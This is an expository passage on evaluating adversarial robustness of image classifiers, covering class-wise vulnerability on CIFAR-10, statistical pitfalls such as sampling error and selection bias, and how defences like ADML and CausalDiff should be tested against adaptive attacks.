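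## Comparing vulnerability across classes

A network's average accuracy under attack can hide large differences between classes. On CIFAR-10, a defended network may correctly classify over 70% of attacked automobile images but only about 25% of attacked cat images. The gap can look larger or smaller depending on which effect is compared and how many test images each class has, and sometimes the class that ranks last changes too.

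### The effect within one class

With correctness as the outcome, the class-conditional effect is the average treatment effect among images whose true label is $c$:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[C(1) - C(0) \mid Y = c].$$

The effect for class $c$, $\Delta_c$, is the class's robust accuracy minus its clean accuracy. The overall effect is the mean of the $\Delta_c$, weighted by each class's share of the images.

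Attacks do more harm on cat photographs than on automobile photographs, but this difference is not an effect of the class itself. The two groups differ in shape, background and how closely they resemble other classes, and any of these might be responsible. Similarly, a drug may lower blood pressure less at one hospital than at another because the first has older patients, in which case moving a patient between hospitals would not change the drug's effect. Researchers cannot turn a cat into an automobile and keep everything else the same, but they can change the background or the other classes that the network has to learn.

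### The same classes stay weak

In the comparison that led to ADML, Lee and colleagues measured robust accuracy by class on CIFAR-10 across several architectures and versions of adversarial training. The profile was nearly the same each time, and the weak classes stayed weak even with deeper networks and newer defences. Lee and colleagues attributed this to defences that strengthen the correlation between attacked images and labels without capturing causal relations, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. The pattern's persistence across networks and defences suggests at least as strongly that the photographs themselves are the cause.

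Tian, Kuang and colleagues had already drawn that conclusion in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021). The table gives some of their results for a WideResNet under PGD. TRADES and MART are versions of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, and MART concentrates on misclassified images.

| Robust accuracy | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
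|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% |
| All classes | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% |

Differences in clean accuracy between classes are also similar across networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) listed how far each class's accuracy was above or below the network's average. They compared these lists between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists differ only in scale. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was above 0.93 for every pair of architectures. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made even less difference.

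The gap between classes also depends on the attack. When Tian and colleagues replaced a one-step attack with PGD, the first network in the table lost 16.2 points of accuracy on cats and 9.6 on automobiles. They then modified PGD to work better on images where the network's confidence is spread over several classes, as it often is for animals. Against a fourth defence, hypersphere embedding, the modified attack lowered accuracy on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%, but on automobiles by only 7.5 points. A weak attack can therefore make the classes look more equal than they are. *GF-Score* (2026) avoids this problem by evaluating each class with certificates instead of attacks, and it can audit networks that are already trained.

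### Averaging over the weakest classes

Lee and colleagues ranked the classes by robust accuracy under PGD and averaged that accuracy over the weakest 10%, 30% and 50% of classes. For the first network in the table, the weakest 10% is the cat class alone, with a robust accuracy of 25.3%. The weakest 30% adds deer and dogs and averages 33.5%, and the weakest 50% adds birds and frogs and averages 39.4%.

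These averages were noticeably higher with ADML than with ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets tested (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet), so the weak classes do benefit. But ADML also raises overall accuracy, by about 9 points under PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If every class gained 9 points, all three averages would rise by 9 and the gap between classes would stay the same. To show that ADML helps weak classes in particular, one would have to compare their gain with the average gain.

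*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the accuracy of the weakest classes, as well as the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average. This ratio is 0.29, 0.29 and 0.26 for the three networks in the table. The ratio has a similar weakness, because raising every class's accuracy by the same amount lowers it without narrowing the gaps between classes.

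### Rankings under different estimands

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports clean and robust error rates for four classes, before and after adversarial training. These rates give the following effects of a PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 88.7% | 90.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
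| Robust accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy drop, in points | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| **Adversarial training** | | | | |
| Clean accuracy | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 17.3% | 33.6% | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy drop, in points | 47.9 | 39.5 | 34.4 | 28.2 |
| Attack success rate | 73.5% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 30.0% |

For the ordinary network, all four classes have the same robust accuracy, and the attack succeeds on every image that the network first classified correctly. Automobiles appear most vulnerable and cats least when vulnerability is measured by the drop in accuracy, but that difference only reflects their clean accuracy.

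After adversarial training, cats rank last among these four classes on all three measures, but the measures need not agree across all ten classes. The largest drop for any class in this network was 55.9 points, well above the drop for cats, so some other class has a larger drop than cats even though more of its images are still classified correctly.

The choice of estimand also affects how effective a remedy appears. Xu and colleagues split a class's robust error into its clean error and a "boundary error", which equals the accuracy drop. Giving more weight to the boundary error for deer during training reduced it but raised their clean error. Deer therefore became less vulnerable as measured by the accuracy drop, but much of the improvement came from images that the network now misclassified without any attack.

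Clean accuracy alone does not determine how vulnerable a class is. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an artificial example in which a network classifies three classes about equally well, but one class lies much closer to a decision boundary, so smaller perturbations are enough to cause misclassification.

A further estimand is how often a class is the wrong answer given, which matters to anyone who acts on a particular prediction. Benz and colleagues came across a striking case when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy fell to 41.6%, but accuracy on frogs was far higher than on any other class, and the network also labelled many images of other things "frog". The frogs look robust because "frog" had become the network's favourite answer. (Under most of the natural corruptions in that test, such as frost and pixelation, the weakest class was dog instead of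 cat.)

### Similar classes

Benz and colleagues suggested that classifiers do badly on cats and dogs because the two classes share features. The errors under Tian and colleagues' attack on a network trained with TRADES fit this explanation. The network classified 262 of 1,000 cats correctly under the attack, compared with 710 before it. It labelled 254 of the other 738 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, and 641 in total as other animals.

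Retraining gives stronger evidence because it changes the neighbouring classes while keeping the photographs the same. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind ADML, trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on cats and four classes that are not animals. Cats were the weakest class in the first network and the strongest in the second. They also trained networks to tell birds from one other class at a time, and accuracy on birds rose as the other class changed from deer to horses to trucks. The cat photographs alone therefore do not explain why cats are a hard class on CIFAR-10.

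Tian and colleagues retrained the network after removing dogs from the training set. Of 200 cat images that the network had classified as "dog" under attack, 119 now withstood the attack. Some might have recovered after any retraining, and removing trucks instead would have been a useful control. In another experiment, they kept the dogs but reduced the weight of the robustness penalty for that class from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs, so the vulnerability of cats depends at least partly on how the network is trained on dogs.

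Across the ten classes, *DAFA* found that robust accuracy correlates with a class's average distance from the others but not with the variance within the class. This is weaker evidence than the retraining because it rests on only ten points and the distances come from the trained network itself. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together, so the distance may partly result from the confusion.

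### Intrinsic difficulty

Some classes may also be harder because their members vary more. Xu and colleagues analysed two normally distributed classes, one wider than the other, and showed that adversarial training moves the boundary in favour of the narrow class. For example, suppose each image is one number. The wide class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the narrow class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move any image by 1. Standard training picks the boundary with the lowest average error without the attack, while adversarial training minimises the average error under attack.

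| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.34 | 0.24 |
| Clean error, wide class | 12% | 19% |
| Clean error, narrow class | 5% | 1% |
| Error under attack, wide class | 25% | 35% |
| Error under attack, narrow class | 25% | 11% |

With the ordinary boundary, the attack happens to hurt both classes about equally. Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23% by misclassifying more of the wide class. *CFA* (2023) reaches a similar result with a model in which the harder class has less reliable robust features.

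The distance between classes also matters in the same model. Moving the narrow class from −2 to −4 and retraining the network reduces the wide class's error under attack from 35% to 12%, and the gap between the two classes' errors from 24 points to 7. *DAFA* proves a general version of this result. Similarity and intrinsic difficulty are therefore largely compatible explanations, since vulnerability depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. For CIFAR-10, though, the experiments so far support distance more directly.

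### Backgrounds

Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds. They replaced the background of all 1,000 test cat images with white, and the number classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403, while the number classified correctly without an attack rose only from 710 to 742. The number misclassified as dogs fell from 254 to 136.

Backgrounds vary within the cat class, so intervening on them gives better evidence about causes than comparing cats with automobiles does. The test doesn't establish that backgrounds explain the gap between the two classes, because it covered only cats and a white background might help automobiles just as much.

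### Training for the weak classes

Most remedies give weak classes more weight in the loss or a larger perturbation budget during training. These can narrow the gap by making strong classes worse. Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight after each pass through the data if its accuracy was below average, and lowered it otherwise. Under attack, accuracy on cats, the weakest class, had been more than 30 points below average, and the reweighting roughly halved that gap. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the fall in the average.

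*DAFA* takes weight mainly from easier classes that resemble the weak class. The table compares it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a strong adaptive attack. FRL is the method of Xu and colleagues, and WAT concentrates training on the worst class.

| | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| With FRL | 44.68% | 25.84% |
| With WAT | 46.30% | 28.55% |
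| With CFA | 50.78% | 27.62% |
| With DAFA | 49.05% | 30.53% |

DAFA gained 9.2 points on the weakest class and lost less than one point on average, as one would expect if similar classes are the main problem. CFA had an even better average, perhaps because it also averages the network's weights during training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most earlier methods for setting class weights by rules of thumb and instead optimises those weights together with the network.

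### Sampling error

A class's measured accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. If its true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images of it, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a class's measured accuracy, when its true accuracy is 50%, is 1.6 percentage points with the 1,000 evaluation images per class in CIFAR-10, 5 points with the 100 in CIFAR-100, and 7 points with the 50 in Tiny-ImageNet.

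The weakness of cats on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be chance, but the order of deer, dogs and birds could be. For the network with ordinary adversarial training, these three classes lie within 2.4 points of one another, and the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 2.2 points. Tian and colleagues ran some of their attacks on only 200 images per class. In one of those tests, cats came last with 38.5% and birds next to last with 39.0%, a difference of one image.

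On CIFAR-100, the accuracy measured for the weakest class can be little more than sampling noise. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports a worst-class robust accuracy of 2.00% for a network trained with CFA. That is 2 images out of 100, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. In the *DAFA* experiments, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 1.33% to 2.33%, a difference of one image. These two figures are averages over 15 saved networks, which reduces the randomness from training but not from the choice of test images, because all 15 were tested on the same ones.

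The randomness of training also affects robust accuracy for the weakest class more than the average. *DAFA* trained each network on CIFAR-10 three times with different random seeds. With TRADES alone, average robust accuracy varied by ±0.18 points, and the weakest class's robust accuracy varied by ±1.19 points. A weakest-class result taken only from the best run therefore partly reflects luck.

### Choosing the weakest classes

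Selection adds a bias of its own, because the classes with the lowest scores are partly those with the unluckiest test images. Suppose every class has a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, so that no class is weaker than another. The measure that Lee and colleagues used would still be expected to give roughly these results:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 200 |
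| Images per class | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Weakest 10% of classes | 48% | 41% | 38% |
| Weakest 30% | 48% | 44% | 42% |
| Weakest 50% | 49% | 46% | 44% |

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports the average score of the weakest 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet instead of the score of the single weakest class, partly because those datasets have few images per class. Averaging over more classes makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the bias, as the table shows.

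The bias is smaller in practice because real classes differ in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Tian and colleagues measured a variance of 213 squared percentage points between class accuracies, and sampling error can account for at most 25 of that. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the weakest 10% of classes would appear about 3 points weaker than they are, instead of 9. With the same true differences and only 50 images per class, they would appear about 6 points weaker.

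The bias can also make a new network seem better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose a researcher picks the old network's weakest classes and then tests the new network on the same classes and images. This choice makes the old network's score too low, but it lowers the new network's score only to the extent that both networks tend to misclassify the same images. The new network would then score higher even if it were no better. If the researcher instead picks the weakest classes separately for each network, both scores are too low by similar amounts and most of the bias cancels, but the two scores may describe different classes.

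With cross-fitting, the researcher chooses the weakest classes on one half of the test images and measures their accuracy on the other half, so the selection no longer biases the reported accuracy downward. On Tiny-ImageNet, this leaves only 25 images per class for each step, which makes the choice of classes less reliable.

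## Comparing vulnerability across defences

Nobody can change the class of a pictured object, but anyone who trains a network can decide whether to defend it. A study of a defence therefore has two treatments, the defence and the attack. The defence can affect the classification of ordinary and attacked images differently, and the attacker can respond to it.

### The attack and the defence in one table

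Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, then continued training it with ADML. Their four accuracies form a two-by-two table.

| | No attack | AutoAttack | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 49.5% | 33.6 points |
| With ADML | 84.5% | 55.6% | 28.9 points |
| Effect of ADML | +1.4 | +6.1 | −4.7 |

ADML raises accuracy by 1.4 points without an attack and by 6.1 points under one. The 4.7-point difference is the interaction between ADML and the attack, and it equals the amount by which ADML reduces the accuracy drop.

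The interaction is a poor score for a defence because the drop in accuracy under attack also shrinks when the defence lowers clean accuracy. Results for the same network on three datasets show this.

| | Change in clean accuracy | Change under AutoAttack | Reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.4 | +6.1 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.7 | +2.7 | 5.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −4.2 | +5.8 | 10.0 |

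ADML raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether or not images are attacked. On Tiny-ImageNet it raises expected accuracy only if more than 42% of incoming images have been attacked, and on CIFAR-100 only if more than 50% have. Judged by the drop in accuracy under attack, however, ADML performs best on Tiny-ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10.

### Direct and total effects of a defence

The two networks in the AutoAttack column were tested on different perturbations, because the attack uses the network's weights. In the *CausalAdv* graph of Zhang and colleagues, with a node added for the prediction, a defence can therefore affect the prediction both by changing the network's output for a given image and by changing the perturbation the attack finds.

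Write $A(i,j)$ for the accuracy of network $i$ on perturbations computed for network $j$, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the defended network. Then

$$\underbrace{A(1,1)-A(0,0)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{A(1,0)-A(0,0)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{A(1,1)-A(1,0)}_{\text{attacker's response}}.$$

Reusing the baseline's perturbations on the defended network estimates the defence's direct effect, while generating new attacks for each network, as Lee and colleagues did, estimates its total effect, which includes the attacker's response. That response normally makes the defence less effective, so the direct effect overstates how well the defence works.

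The gap can be large even when the "defence" is just training the same network again from a different random start. Nakkiran's modified attack fooled its target network on 98.6% of images and a freshly trained network on 0.8%. Measured with the old perturbations, retraining would appear to cut the attack's success by almost 98 percentage points. But if the attacker ran the same attack on the new network, it would succeed about as often as before, so the total effect of retraining is roughly zero.

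The direct effect measures how well the defence works against an attacker who has already sent out altered images and cannot change them. But security depends on how well it works against an attacker who can copy or query the new network and change the images accordingly.

### Adaptive attacks

Rerunning a standard attack such as PGD may still not be enough, because some defences add a detector, a compression step or random changes to the image, and PGD may get no useful gradient through these parts. An adaptive attack is designed to handle each of them.

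*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three studies that defeated proposed defences. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on obscuring their gradients, and got around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that they examined. A defence's measured gain is therefore weak evidence of security until somebody has tried hard to attack that particular defence.

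The methods for adapting an attack to a defence are well known. If a step such as JPEG compression has no usable gradient, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute one. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that such attacks, with a budget of 4/255, reduced accuracy to nearly zero for JPEG compression and for a defence based on random transformations. Its own defence kept 58.73% accuracy on one network under an adapted AutoAttack.

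*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows how much a detector can inflate a result. It defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by editing the model and using a "probe response" to detect attacks. The attacker maximises the edited model's loss minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for setting off the detector.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
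| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% | 39.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% | 26.9 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% | 32.1 |

A real attacker would choose the best $\beta$ for each model rather than use the same value in both columns. The best value is 0 against the undefended model and 0.1 against the defended one, so on these figures the effect of the defence is 27.2 points. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) uses similar reasoning. It tests adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, because they were trained on PGD examples and testing them with PGD would overstate their robustness. It tests its own defence with adaptive versions of both attacks.

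Measured vulnerability also depends on the attacker's skill. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), language models tried to break published defences. One defence with 84.6% clean accuracy kept 82.7% accuracy against OpenAI's o1 and 83.8% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, but only 0.7% against a combination of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and o3. These models are now old, and their successors may break defences that withstood them.

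ADML is easier to test than most of these defences because it changes only the training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no detector or randomness. Its gain still depends partly on the attack. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ADML adds 13.6 points under PGD but 8.2 under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might reduce the gain further.

### How much accuracy ADML adds

Lee and colleagues added ADML to four defences on eight networks and three datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 95 of the 96 combinations, by as much as 12.3 points. In the exception, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with adversarial weight perturbation on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 49.9% to 49.5%. Clean accuracy rose in every CIFAR-10 test but fell for most of the convolutional networks on the other two datasets.

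They also started from five stronger defences, which train on extra images produced by a generative model.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Clean | With ADML | AutoAttack | With ADML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORT | 87.0% | 88.1% | 60.6% | 66.4% |
| Gowal | 86.0% | 87.4% | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| HAT | 88.2% | 89.5% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| SCORE | 88.0% | 89.9% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Wang | 91.4% | 91.8% | 64.0% | 70.5% |

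On CIFAR-100 the gains under AutoAttack were similar, between 5.4 and 6.9 points. Surprisingly, they are no smaller than for the plain ResNet-18, even though the benefits of two methods for improving the same thing usually overlap. ADML may add something that extra images do not, or it may produce networks on which AutoAttack is less effective.

For convolutional networks, ADML adds ten passes through the data, at a much lower learning rate, after 120 passes of adversarial training. The natural control is ten more passes of the original defence at the same lower rate. The earlier ablation suggests that extra training is not the main reason for the gain, but it did not include the five stronger defences. The tables give no margins of error, and no independent replication seems to have been published. Gains this large and consistent, from so little extra training, should be easy to reproduce,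 so a replication would be informative whether it succeeded or failed.

### Whether θ tracks robustness

Lee and colleagues also compare networks by the causal parameter θ, dividing its average magnitude after ADML by its average magnitude after adversarial training alone. If θ measured vulnerability, a larger fall in its magnitude should go with a larger gain in robust accuracy.

| | θ, as a share of baseline | Gain under AutoAttack |
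|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 6.1 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 77.9% | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.3% | 3.5 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 69.7% | 2.7 |
| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 5.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 10.7% | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.1% | 12.3 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 2.1% | 6.5 |

For the ResNet-18, θ falls by a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than nine-tenths on Tiny-ImageNet, but the gain in robust accuracy is almost the same on both. The other three networks gain more on Tiny-ImageNet, where θ falls further. Within each dataset, though, the fall in θ is a poor predictor of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet. With four networks per dataset, a moderate relationship could still exist, but θ cannot replace a robustness test.

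One likely reason is that θ depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so a network can lower it by becoming more confident in its mistakes. This can lower θ much more on Tiny-ImageNet, because the weight $1/p - 1$ (where $p$ is the confidence in the wrong class) can reach 199 with 200 classes but only 9 with 10 classes. Reporting each network's average confidence in its errors would show whether this happened.

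Selection is another reason, because each network is scored only on the perturbations that fool it. Suppose an attack fools the baseline on 50 images, with θ equal to 4 on ten of them and 1 on the other forty, for an average of 1.6. If a defence stops the attack on the ten images with the higher θ, the average over the remaining 40 is 1.0, or 62.5% of the baseline. If a second defence instead stops it on ten of the others, the average is 1.75, or 109% of the baseline. Measured by average θ, the first defence reduces vulnerability and the second increases it, although each protects ten images and changes nothing else.

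In all eight cases, θ fell by a larger proportion in the weakest tenth of classes than overall. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that ADML especially helps those classes, but confidence and selection could produce the same pattern.

### Recent causal defences

Papers on newer defences described as causal mostly report accuracy, which makes the defences easier to compare. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) perturb images to make the network more confident in the correct class, then use its output on these images as a target during adversarial training. They found that such perturbations draw the network's attention to the background, so they subtract the background's contribution from the target where they judge it harmful.

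To judge that, they replace the object with noise and see whether the probability of the correct class falls. This measures the effect of the object, not of the background. Take a boat photographed in a desert, with a probability of 0.60 for "boat" in the full picture and 0.01 once noise covers the boat. Their score is then close to +1, which they read as a supportive or neutral background, and almost none of the desert's contribution is subtracted. But the desert may be misleading, and removing it might raise the probability to 0.95. (They do remove backgrounds in a separate test on ImageNet, where accuracy falls for many classes and rises for some others.)

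The method reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.46 points higher than its predecessor, with 85.92% clean accuracy. On other networks and datasets, the advantage was between 1.1 and 1.7 points. These gains are modest, but the architecture, data and training schedule were held the same, so the method is a plausible cause.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report far higher figures in *CausalDiff*. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to build each image from two sets of hidden factors. One set determines the label and the other covers everything else, such as fur colour. To classify an image, the program alters it to make it more probable under the model, searches for the hidden factors that best reproduce the altered image, and predicts the label from the first set alone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90.23% without an attack and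 83.01% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

*CausalDiff*'s result would be a large advance on the best network in Bunzel's comparison, which has 75.28%, if it held up against an adaptive attack. There are reasons to doubt that it would. Purification alone gives 74.61% and the causal factors alone give 69.14%, so the result depends on combining them. The combined computation is long and partly random, and attacks work badly on computations of that kind. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack with approximate and averaged gradients, which should suit such a defence, but accuracy under it was 88.48%, higher than under AutoAttack. The same attack left DiffPure, an older purification method, at 81.40%, against 53.12% under AutoAttack. Their version of the attack was evidently weak, so its failure against *CausalDiff* is little evidence of robustness. To exclude defences that merely frustrate gradient-based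 attacks, RobustBench restricts the models it admits, and *CausalDiff* would probably not qualify.

The ranking also depends on how one combines results from different attacks. *CausalDiff* averages accuracy on two versions of AutoAttack and on StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| | AutoAttack, 8/255 | StAdv | Average of three attacks | Lowest of three |
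|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | 70.90% | 2.93% | 47.85% | 2.93% |
| DICE, an earlier causal defence | 37.51% | 82.46% | 53.85% | 37.51% |
| *CausalDiff* | 83.01% | 89.84% | 86.39% | 83.01% |

The average measures accuracy against an attacker who picks a method at random. An attacker who can choose the best method for each image would reduce each defence's accuracy to its lowest figure or below, since different attacks may succeed on different images. In the same table, two versions of *CausalAdv* reach only 8.76% and 24.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training usually does much better, and its objective is very similar to that of *CausalAdv*, so the retested networks may not represent the method well.

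The hybrid classifier that Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024 uses an ordinary VGG network to extract features and a generative model to estimate how probable the image and features would be under each class. Without adversarial training, its accuracy stayed above 80% under PGD perturbations of size 0.05 and was 50% at 0.1. These sizes are hard to compare with the usual budget. Zhao and colleagues say they measure PGD perturbations by Euclidean (L2) length, for which the leaderboard allows 0.5, but an undefended VGG's accuracy fell below 20% at sizes under 0.05, which seems too large a drop for L2 perturbations that small.

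Their tests also don't rule out that the attacks missed adversarial examples. They used only PGD and a one-step attack, not AutoAttack, and the one-step attack lowered accuracy by less than 10 points even at the largest perturbation size, 0.2. The classifier draws random values for each prediction, including one meant to represent the perturbation. As printed, the training objective never adjusts the part of the network that produces this value, so the value may act as noise at test time. An attack using gradients averaged over the random draws would show how much of the robustness comes from any such noise.

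Leaderboard positions do not isolate the effect of a defence either, because RobustBench entries differ in architecture and some use additional training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues' defence ranks fifth with a WideResNet-70-16, while another defence ranks ninth with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. With ADML, Wang's defence reached 70.5% on a WideResNet-28-10, slightly below the 70.90% that *CausalDiff* lists for it without ADML.

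### Variation between training runs

Training the same network twice under the same conditions gives different accuracies. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an adversarially trained network similar to ResNet-18 averaged 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three runs. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 0.08 points, though three runs give at best a rough estimate of the spread.

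For a claim about one finished network, this variation is irrelevant. A claim about a *defence* concerns the networks that the defence would produce, so each training run is one patient and the test images are repeated measurements of that patient. If each of two methods has $r$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the networks differ in correctness on a share $q$ of the $n$ test images, the standard error of the difference is roughly

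$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{r} + \frac{q}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.54$ points, $q = 20\%$ and 10,000 test images, it is about 0.9 points for one run per defence and 0.6 points for five. Testing on more images shrinks only the second term.

By this measure, ADML's 6.1-point gain is about seven standard errors, so chance variation in training is not the main concern. The 1.46-point gain reported by Luo and colleagues is only 1.6 standard errors, and their case rests more on finding a gain in each of several settings. For *CausalDiff*, the number of test images matters more than variation in training. Its CIFAR-10 accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the standard error of its 83.01% accuracy is 1.7 points.

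*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) uses a better design, though for a different outcome: how much a face recognition network leaks to attacks that use its weights to reconstruct the faces it learned from. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy predicted this leakage with an $R^2$ of about 0.95, but the networks also differed in privacy defence, architecture and dataset.

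They therefore ran an experiment with ten ResNet-152 networks. They chose five at random and trained them with an added loss term that rewards reliance on fragile features, the reverse of adversarial training. An outside classifier recognised 84% of the faces reconstructed from the control networks and 6.5% of those from the treated ones.

Random assignment keeps a researcher from giving the favoured method the luckier starts or the newer software, and the five runs in each group show how much results vary by chance. But there are only 252 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, so a test that relies only on the random assignment cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or 0.8%. Torp and colleagues report a value below $10^{-16}$, which depends on their regression's assumptions about how the runs vary. This hardly matters here because the effect is so large, but it would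 matter for a gain of one or two points.

Their results also show that a large attack budget can hide a difference between defences. At a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network they tested to 0%. With changes of at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, an undefended ResNet-152 kept 89.9% accuracy, while one with a privacy defence called TL-DMI fell to 0%.

Repeated runs cannot make up for a weak attack, so *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses adaptive attacks to retest nine privacy defences, including the one from this experiment.

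The same design would suit ADML. A researcher could adversarially train ten networks, then train each for ten more passes, using ADML on five chosen at random and ordinary adversarial training on the rest. The researcher would then generate new attacks against each network. A third group could use ADML with the weight τ set to 1.
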